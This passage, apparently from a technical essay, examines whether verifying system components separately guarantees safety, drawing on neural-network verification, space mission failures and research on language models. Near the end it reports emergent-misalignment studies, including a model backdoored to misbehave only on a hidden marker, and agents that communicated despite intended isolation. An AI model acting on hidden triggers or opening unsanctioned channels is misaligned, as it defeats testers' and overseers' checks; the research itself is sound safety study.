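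This monitor has seven states. When Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the width of the taxiway into 101 strips, the monitor had 301 states, and the program built it in 82 seconds from a model of M₁ with 92,709 states. The size of the network made no difference, because the analysis does not use the network's internals. The researchers confirmed with a separate program that the monitored system never breaks either safety property.

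However, the monitor often stops the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the chance of a stop approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the error rates used for the table, the first reading sends a correctly placed aircraft to the right 29% of the time, and the next reading fails to correct it 26% of the time. The monitor would halt about 8% of runs within two steps and 27% within five. These figures come from a crude model in which a single turn carries the aircraft a third of the way across the taxiway, so they are weak evidence of how the real system would perform. They do show that a system can be guaranteed safe and still stop too often to be useful.

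The guarantee also depends on M₁ being accurate. If a gust of wind or a patch of ice moves the aircraft in a way M₁ leaves out, the monitor will miscalculate the aircraft's position and may accept a reading that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. A second position sensor would help, but engineers would have to verify it too.

### Replacing "always" with a probability

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) criticizes contract-based methods because a contract specifies what a network must do but not how dangerous the system is when the network fails. A contract that the network breaks one time in ten is therefore of limited use. The alternative is to replace the camera and network in the analysis with a table of error rates and calculate how often the whole system fails.

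In *Closed-loop Analysis*, Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a table by counting. Of 7,035 images taken with the nose pointing straight, the network classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly, 2,139 (30.4%) as pointing left and 148 (2.1%) as pointing right. The model uses these rates as the probabilities of each reading when the aircraft is pointing straight. The program PRISM combines them with the models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second.

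The system also had a guard that monitored neuron activity inside the network. Software had found patterns of activity that tended to accompany errors of more than a metre or more than 5 degrees. When such a pattern appeared, the system discarded the reading and took another picture, and it stopped after a set number of consecutive failures. About 82% of the images passed. On those, the network classified the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the position 66% of the time, up from 62%. The calculated chance of an accident fell, and the chance of a needless stop was very small.

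That last result assumes that pictures fail independently of one another. If 18% of pictures fail, ten failures in a row would then happen about four times in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart show the same glare and skid marks, so one failure makes another more likely.

Counting also misses rare mistakes. Among 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway, the network never reported that the aircraft was on the right, which would be a particularly dangerous error. By the 3/n rule, finding no such errors in 398 images still allows a true rate of up to 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but they left out transitions that had never occurred, and the calculation could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

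The guarantees depend on the images being representative, which is an explicit assumption. Watson and colleagues show how much this matters: TaxiNet judged the angle correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright set but only 53.87% in a dark one. Pooling equal numbers of each would give 72.6%, which is wrong for both conditions. They instead build a separate table for each condition and chain them together, so that the aircraft's likely positions at the end of a bright stretch become the starting positions for a dark one. They also prove rules that limit the chance of an error when the conditions and their order are not known in advance. A domain expert still has to list the possible conditions, and may leave out one such as a wet taxiway at night with one broken lamp. Pasareanu replies to worries about unrepresentative data that a system should at least be safe in the average case, which is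 reasonable, but only as a minimum. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks such guarantees against data from the place of deployment.

### What the method needs from the system

An end-to-end version of TaxiNet could also have been held to a written specification. TaxiNet outputs a position, but in the simple model its readings matter only through the three commands they produce. If Boeing had trained one network to go straight from picture to steering command, engineers could have derived the same table and checked the commands against it. The main loss would have been the chance to catch a bad reading before it became a command.

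The method needs a safety property that people can state in physical terms and a trustworthy model of whatever the network's output acts on. Both are available for a taxiway. The model is harder to build for a city street, because it would have to include how cyclists and other drivers respond to the car. For a chatbot, M₁ would be the person reading the answer and whatever that person does next, and nobody has a model of that which could be used to work out which answers are tolerable.

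### How far direct proof reaches

Other researchers try to prove the second line of the rule by analysing the network's arithmetic. They write a property as a range of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in that range. Most of the leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and split the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose.

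A network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows the procedure. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x), another computes b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output is y = a − b. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. Taken separately, a can be as large as 1 and b as small as 0, which allows y = 1 and proves nothing. So the program splits the range of x:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, a is at most 0.5 and b is 0, so y is at most 0.5.
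- For x from 0.5 to 0.75, a is at most 0.75 and b is at least 0, so y is at most 0.75.
- For x from 0.75 to 1, a is at most 1 and b is at least 0.25, so y is at most 0.75.

The three ranges cover every input, and the property holds. Testing individual values of x could not have shown this, however many an engineer tried. But the number of pieces can grow quickly, because programs can also split by whether each neuron is on or off, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

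The field's first landmark case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An experimental version consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Because the inputs are physical quantities, people can write requirements for the network. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice. In 2017 researchers checked ten such properties with a solver called Reluplex. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu later proved 177 regions of the input space safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. They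 also found inputs that produced the wrong advice, which the developers confirmed.

Progress since then has been large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held in July 2026 with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The contest still included ACAS Xu, but gave each tool under two minutes per property.

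| Problem set | Parameters in each network | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations |
| Engine-part lifetime (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimated remaining life stays in range, or changes in the right direction |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
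| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

VGGNet16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but the properties proved about it are much narrower. A proof about ACAS Xu can cover every approach from straight ahead, while a proof about VGGNet16 covers one photograph of a dog and its near copies, and doesn't establish what happens with a photograph of a different dog. Checking that a label stays the same under small changes to the image is popular because people can specify this property without defining what a dog looks like.

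Developers can train networks to be easier to prove things about, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one network that classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly, and is provably right on 66% even when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design gets 57% right and 35% provably right. Across six such networks, the strongest tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts, with a limit of about 17 minutes each.

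The tools can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and some of its problems have known answers so that the organisers can catch faulty proofs. A late bug caused one entrant to submit invalid counterexamples. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the second-placed tool over two months. Many methods are also based on exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers, so an answer very close to the limit can change from one machine to another. An engineer who relied on such a proof in a safety case would need evidence about both the tool and the network.

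The sentence classifier is the closest example to a language model. It can detect, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot, so that the system can be sure to answer honestly. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools prove properties only of the small network that reads the list, not of the language model. If the language model turns an unusual wording into numbers outside the range the proof covers, the proof doesn't apply.

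The model from which Jin and colleagues deleted dangerous knowledge has 35 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGGNet16. Faster tools might eventually handle models that large, but a proof would still require a property stated as a range of inputs and a condition on the output. "Never help anyone build a weapon" does not have that form. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes both scale and specification as severe obstacles to direct proof about such models. It suggests using language models to draft specifications from documents written for people, with independent checks on every draft.

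### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Aviation regulators have responded to missing specifications by asking for more evidence about data and training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. It published its first guidance in 2021 for systems that assist humans, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work in a team with humans. In November 2025 it proposed turning the approach into formal specifications.

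Under EASA's approach, a developer passes requirements down from the aircraft to the learned component in the usual way, defines the conditions in which the component will operate, and writes requirements for the data. The developer must then show that the data cover those conditions and that the network performs well on examples it has not seen, both before and after engineers install it on the aircraft's computer. For TaxiNet, the data requirements would have to include dark taxiways. Part of the specification therefore describes the examples instead of the function. This is reasonable when nobody can describe the function, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the actuator's tests, because a network can learn the wrong function from good data.

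Standards bodies have taken a similar approach. Aircraft makers use standards from SAE and EUROCAE to show regulators that they comply. In 2019 the two bodies began joint work on a process for developing learned components, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, whose component hierarchy does not fit end-to-end learning, with guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI and managing the data behind it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can later develop into a full standard or withdraw. ECSS issued a machine learning handbook for space projects in November 2024. ECSS handbooks offer advice, while its standards contain the requirements that customers write into contracts.

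These documents mainly address a learned component that gets its requirements from a larger system. The component can itself be trained end to end, so a network that steers an aircraft directly from camera images could in principle qualify, provided that someone had derived what its commands must satisfy. The documents help less when the network is nearly the whole system, because its requirement is then the system's requirement, such as "drive safely", and the developer has to show that the data cover everything the system may encounter.

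## Whether verified parts make a safe whole

Suppose engineers specify every part of a system and show that each part meets its specification. By the assume–guarantee rule, the whole system then has the property they want, provided they have also found and checked everything each part assumes about the rest. Space programmes offer useful examples of missed assumptions, because they rely heavily on verifying parts separately and publish official reports when missions fail.

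### Ariane 501: a reused part on a new rocket

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine started. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design, especially the software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

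One piece of that software aligned the units before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but it ran for another 40 seconds because Ariane 4 teams had wanted to be able to restart a late countdown quickly. It calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a format whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number rose in proportion, it would have reached only a fifth of the limit on Ariane 4 by the time it passed the limit on Ariane 5, so the engineers who left the conversion unprotected had some reason to think the number would stay well below the limit.

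The error shut down the backup unit and, about a twentieth of a second later, the active one. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. A backup protects against a random hardware fault, but both units ran the same software, so β in the formula for guards was 100%.

The supplier had tested the inertial unit rigorously, in conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would impose. Nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. The supplier could have run that test on the ground by turning the unit on a table and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. Engineers could also have tested the real units in the laboratory where they simulated complete flights. They had planned to do so, but in 1992 they decided to use software models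 instead, partly because they considered the units already proven. The Board found their reasons technically valid but considered the decision a definite risk.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: the wrong units in a file

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The craft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down, which also nudged it off its path. As NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains, a program on the ground calculated each nudge and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so a nudge of 89 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 20.

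After their last course correction, the navigators expected the Mars Climate Orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above the planet. Investigators later estimated that it passed at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 kilometres at which it could survive.

The software on board did the same calculation in the correct units. Investigators found no sign of an end-to-end test of the ground program, and engineers had either skipped checks of some ground interfaces or done them carelessly. Running one known thruster firing through the program and comparing the file with a hand calculation would have revealed the mistake.

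Sunlight made the error larger. It pressed on the craft's single, off-centre solar panel and sped up the wheels, so the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Mission planners had intended to flip the craft every day to cancel this effect, but they later dropped the flip and did not tell the navigators. By April 1999 the navigators could see that something was wrong with the thruster data, but they could measure the craft's speed only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to it.

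### Mars Polar Lander: a signal that came and went

Ten weeks later NASA also lost the Mars Polar Lander. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause is inferred, but JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, expressed little doubt about it in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the jolt could make the touchdown sensors give a false signal. In tests, these signals lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal lasting d milliseconds, with d between 10 and 20, would therefore be recorded as a touchdown with probability (d − 10)/10, and one lasting 20 or more would always be recorded. When JPL's investigators unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice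 in a cold vacuum chamber, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds.

The software kept the record but did not act on it until the radar showed that the lander was 40 metres up. It then shut down the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about 80 km/h.

To prevent this, the engineers who wrote the system requirements had told the designers not to use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. Whoever passed the requirements down to the software left that sentence out, so neither the software tests nor the system tests covered it. The team did test the software with a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored that sensor, but they didn't test it with a signal that came and went.

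In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly, so the test showed nothing. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors worked. They did not repeat the unfolding test, although it might have revealed the fault. An engineer testing the next lander found the fault by accident. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

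### Starliner: a mission tested in segments

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew without a crew in December 2019. An error in its mission clock prevented the guidance software from calculating the engine burn that should have put it into orbit (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The capsule landed safely but never reached the International Space Station. AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review* reports that a joint review found two software errors and a communication problem, and made 80 recommendations.

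Boeing's Starliner capsule had taken the time from its rocket, and its clock was about 11 hours off. John Mulholland, who then ran the programme, told reporters in February 2020 that Boeing had divided the mission into phases and tested the software on each. The tests that included the rocket ended when the capsule separated, before the capsule's engine burn. Mulholland said a longer test would have revealed the error.

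Dividing a mission into phases also creates interfaces, because the software stores data in one phase and uses it in the next. Here, that data was the clock reading. NASA had Boeing improve its end-to-end tests, using simulators close enough to the real hardware to reveal faults. Starliner's first crewed flight also ran into trouble, partly because of neglected parts. Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in qualification, the testing that shows a part can withstand its working conditions.

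### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents, like the system failures Bloomfield and Rushby describe, begin without any part breaking. She calls these component interaction accidents. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, the legs unfolded, the sensors gave their usual brief signal, and the software followed its written requirements.

Her argument depends on separating reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, which engineers can measure on a bench. Whether it is safe depends on its surroundings. A kettle whose switch never closes is unreliable but safe, because the water stays cold. The lander's software was reliable but probably destroyed the lander. Engineers therefore cannot work out whether the whole is safe from the reliability of each part alone.

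Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Programs, pilots, managers and regulators all give commands meant to keep a system within safe limits, and each relies on a model of the system's current state. If the model is wrong, a controller that works exactly as designed can give a disastrous command. The lander's software, for example, had recorded a touchdown while the lander was still 40 metres up.

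Her method for finding such cases in advance is called STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), and the lander shows how they work:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss here is the lander, and one hazard is that the engines stop while it is still high up. This gives a rule for the whole system: the engines must keep running until a leg touches the ground.
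2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight software commands the engines, and the radar and leg sensors send information back to it.
3. They ask how each command could be dangerous: if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. The order to stop the engines is dangerous at 40 metres, and also dangerous if it comes much more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, because the lander could tip over.
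4. They look for ways in which each dangerous command could come about. A sensor might give a false signal as the legs unfold, and the software might store it. The analysts then write a requirement to prevent this, such as that the software shall discard every touchdown reading from above 40 metres.

Analysts can apply STPA to a neural network as a single box, because the method does not require them to know what is inside a controller. Researchers did this for the network that was to fly an aircraft in formation. STPA's last step is harder for a network, though, because nobody can look up what value it has stored for "touched down".

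STPA produces requirements but no failure rate, and it can miss failures the analysts don't think of. Thinking of the right failure may not be enough either. Before the Mars Polar Lander arrived, more than 50 senior experts at JPL drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a mission could fail. They included a false touchdown signal, but the contractor's incorrect description of the software reassured them.

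### Were these failures of the method?

Engineers who defend verification by parts reply that in each case somebody left out a step that the method requires. The Mars Climate Orbiter supports them best. Its interface specification gave the right units, but one program didn't follow it, and nobody checked the program against the specification. The investigators of the other losses also asked for the method to be applied more thoroughly, and did not suggest that engineers stop dividing systems into parts. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted engineers to include trajectories in specifications, search the code for unstated assumptions, and run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. JPL repeated an old rule of spaceflight: "test as you fly, and fly as you test".

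This defence can be too easy, because after almost any accident somebody can name an interface check that would have prevented it. It is more convincing if the engineers could have known beforehand that the check mattered, and in these cases they mostly could. The Ariane partners had the trajectory, and the burn that Starliner missed was in its flight plan. A test of the lander's legs had shown the false signal on 16 June 1997, two weeks before a line-by-line review of the touchdown software that the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.

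Leveson's argument better explains why competent teams keep missing such faults. Testing the lander's parts in pairs would not have revealed the fault. The legs and sensors together produced a brief, harmless signal, and the software handled a stuck sensor correctly. The accident required the legs, the sensors, the software and the 40-metre radar signal, in that order. Among 50 parts there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and no team can test every group. A realistic run of the complete system tests the groups that matter on a normal mission, even those nobody thought to list.

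Testing the joined system under flight conditions would probably have exposed all four faults, so verifying the parts and the declared interfaces is not enough. NASA and ECSS already require joint checks, so the four cases refute only the belief that well-tested parts make those checks optional. That belief is tempting when money is short. NASA wanted the Mars Polar Lander for about half the cost of its previous Mars lander, and much of the contractor's staff worked 60-hour weeks.

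These four cases cannot show how often verified parts fail together, because they are well-known failures, and faults caught by joint tests before launch do not lead to boards of inquiry. They do show that having parts also helps engineers learn what to change after a failure, which they could not learn by judging the system only as a whole. The Ariane Board explained its accident in about five weeks, and engineers reproduced it by running the unit's software with the real trajectory. According to JPL's report on the lander, the repair for the next one was a single added line of code that clears the stored signal.

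### When the parts are AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Developers build teams of agents in which one might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. Such a team looks like a modular architecture, with a role for each agent and messages as the interfaces.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), experts read traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. A language model then applied the same labels to more traces. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines three groups of these kinds, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports their shares of the failures, based on more than 200 traces of seven systems.

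| Group of failures | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Agents broke the rules of their task or role, or had no instruction on when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents ignored one another's messages, drifted off the task or restarted the conversation | 36.9% |
| Checking the result | Nobody checked the work, or the check was wrong | 21.3% |

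The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), so the shares may have shifted. The shares also depend on which seven systems the researchers chose.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their reason: "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". This is close to Leveson's view, but the failure counts give it only modest support. Leveson was writing about parts that had met their specifications, and nobody had verified these agents. An agent that ignores its instructions is a faulty component, and a better model might well follow them. Failures between agents are more relevant to her argument and make up a little over a third of the total.

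*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives clearer examples of failures in how parts interact. In this 2026 study, teams of agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, the agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, they worked in sequence, and the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

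How parts interact can change how well the whole performs. Suppose each of three agents answers correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time, since 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the agents talk first and all adopt the first speaker's view, the team is right 80% of the time. Each agent would score the same in separate tests either way, so a developer could not predict the team's accuracy from those scores alone.

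*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to improve reliability by having redundant agents agree on each step. Like the critics in Drexler's open agency, these agents would have to make independent mistakes. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake, just as the same software fault shut down both of Ariane 5's inertial units.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private, and compares their failures with the 14 kinds. Some of those kinds disappear. For example, these agents can't lose a shared conversation history because they don't have one. New kinds also appear, such as when an agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs. A list of failures compiled from one arrangement of agents is therefore an incomplete guide to the failures of another.

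Finding the agent at fault is itself a research problem. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys methods that study traces, inject deliberate errors, or replay a run with one step changed to see whether the failure goes away. Replays are harder to interpret than a simulation of Ariane's software, because a language model may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the change. Researchers would have to repeat each replay many times. The survey also notes that most methods ignore which agents send messages to which others.

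Agents can also influence one another outside the channels their developers designed. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents had communicated with one another that July, although their developer had meant to isolate them.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. It says that checks at the boundaries between components must also report the wider effects to someone who can act on them. One example is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it later receives. Testing every message between agents would not reveal such a loop, because part of it runs through the outside world.

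### Which conditions failed

Most of the failures involved more than one of the four conditions for decomposition.

| Case | Requirements | Parts testable alone | Declared interfaces | Local changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Failed: the trajectory was missing | Held | Failed: the speed limit in the software was unstated | Failed: moving the unit to a new rocket made its old record a poor guide |
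| Mars Climate Orbiter | Held: the specification gave the right units | Held | Failed: navigators did not know how sunlight affected the wheels | Failed: dropping the daily flip increased the navigation error |
| Mars Polar Lander | Failed: the 40-metre rule was missing | Held | Failed: the software requirements omitted the false signal | No clear evidence |
| Starliner, 2019 | No clear evidence | Failed for mission phases: an early clock reading controlled a later burn | Failed: nobody checked the clock reading across phases | No clear evidence |
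| Teams of AI agents | Often failed: the largest group of failures is here | Held only in part: an agent's tests cannot cover every message it may receive | Failed: a message can contain anything, and agents may find other channels | Probably fails: a new model changes what an agent sends to the others |

The Mars Climate Orbiter's worst error is not in the table, because a program that does not meet a correct specification violates none of the conditions. Ordinary verification is meant to catch this kind of error, but nobody carried it out.

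Undeclared influence is the only failure common to all five rows. On the spacecraft, an engineer could have written each missing influence in an interface document once somebody noticed it: a speed limit, the pressure of sunlight, a signal lasting 25 milliseconds, a clock reading. The remedy for a team of agents is less obvious. A developer can restrict messages to a fixed form, as Zheng and colleagues propose for the record passed between perception and planning. But agents that write to one another in ordinary language are useful largely because they can send things nobody specified in advance.

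## Whether trained networks have separable parts

A trained network may contain too many undeclared influences to list, and only experiments can show how many there are and how strong they are. Researchers have trained small networks to represent many concepts, removed parts of larger ones, and retrained commercial models on narrow tasks to see what else changed.

### How concepts share neurons

Language models probably can't avoid superposition, the overlap between concepts that occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They can answer questions about little-known people, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that there are presumably more such people than neurons in the model.

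Two neurons are enough to hold three concepts. Their activity is a pair of numbers, which a researcher can draw as an arrow on a page. Each concept gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a concept, the network measures how far the arrow reaches in that direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5 and zero replaces it. If the first two are both active, each one reads

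1 − 0.5 = 0.5

which is half the correct value.

How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If three concepts each appear in one text in 100, independently of the others, a text that contains a given concept has about a 2% chance of containing at least one of the other two. If each appears in half of all texts, the chance is 75%. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes small test networks that held more concepts as each one became rarer.

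An engineer who tested the three concepts one at a time would find that each one works. The fault appears only when they are combined, as did the fault that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. With thousands of concepts, nobody can test every combination.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that even arbitrarily large models can have a large fraction of their features in superposition. The 2024 review adds that training networks without this overlap has proved difficult and may be impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more computing power.

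Parts of a network could overlap and still be separate, just as many telephone calls can share one cable. But telephone companies know the limit on how much calls interfere with one another, and nobody has a comparable limit for the concepts in a large language model.

### Removing a part

The simplest way to find out what a part does is to disable it and see what stops working. In language models the result can mislead, because another part may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, and another layer compensated.

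Later researchers measured this self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the model's score for the correct next word. Disabling the head would lower the score by 2 if nothing else changed. If the score falls by only 0.5, later parts of the network have made up the other 1.5, and an engineer who judged the head by its removal would estimate its contribution at a quarter of the true value. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this test to every head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training text. For each head, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens where it had the greatest effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so disabling one of them still made a small but noticeable difference.

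Some of the compensation is plain arithmetic, because the network rescales its activity to a standard size before choosing a word. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and 4 in directions at right angles to each other. Their combined size is 5, so after rescaling they count for 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the first head, the combined size drops to 4 and the second head counts for 1. Its influence on the answer has grown by a quarter, even though the head itself has not changed.

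Spacecraft also have backups, but their designers know which unit backs up which and test each with the other switched off. A researcher who doesn't know that two attention heads back each other up may disable them one at a time and conclude that neither matters.

*The Hydra Effect* also reports evidence for separation. Layers were "relatively loosely coupled", meaning that disabling one layer affected only a few later layers. An engineer could therefore ignore many possible influences between layers, though a few strong ones are enough to invalidate a test of one layer alone.

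### Retraining a part

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a well-known paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, warns that in learned systems "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper's reason is that a learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one input alters how the model uses the others.

For example, suppose a model estimates a temperature from two equally accurate thermometers whose errors are independent. Training gives each a weight of 0.5. If the first thermometer's typical error doubles and the developer retrains the model, the best weights become 0.2 and 0.8, because each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the thermometer's typical error. The second thermometer has not changed, but any earlier finding about how the model responds to it is now out of date. Sculley and colleagues also apply the rule to training settings and the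 choice of data. The rule is a lesson from experience and does not predict how large the side effects will be.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, found that training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming, which surprised many researchers. The team trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning the holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned, such as the view that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of such questions, the rate was about 6%. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

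When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the misalignment disappeared, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. They also produced a model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular marker, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have found nothing wrong.

The same year, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

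Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found none that taught the task as well while leaving the model clearly better aligned on unrelated questions. They also measured how training shifted the model's internal activity, and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on the training prompts and those on the unrelated questions. This suggests that the narrow training changed something that both kinds of prompt use.

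Zhang and colleagues used the model's activity on each question before the narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterward. Developers could use such predictions to choose which questions to retest after an update. Skipping the other questions would mean trusting the predictions for them, which is much harder to justify than relying on a pump that stays within its pressure range.

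### How much the known parts explain

Researchers have named millions of features in language models, but a list of features is useful for verification only if it covers nearly everything the network does. The copy of GPT-4 that researchers rebuilt from features fell far short of that. Attribution graphs are also limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

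The features may also be the wrong ones. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They took 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 features to find.

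When some of the true features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The best type recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The missing features would matter most in a safety case, since dangerous behaviour is usually rare. When all the features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, but another recovered three out of 3,200. In the artificial data, features lie in random directions, and a real network may arrange them in a way that makes them easier to separate.

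Korznikov and colleagues also worked with a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose parameters were partly kept random, or close to random, throughout training. If the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had found the model's own features, the random versions should have scored badly.

| What the score measures | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random versions |
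|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatically generated descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one of the random versions, the directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points during training. Random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so this limit leaves a lot of room for learning. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the scores are too easy to achieve than that the ordinary features are meaningless.

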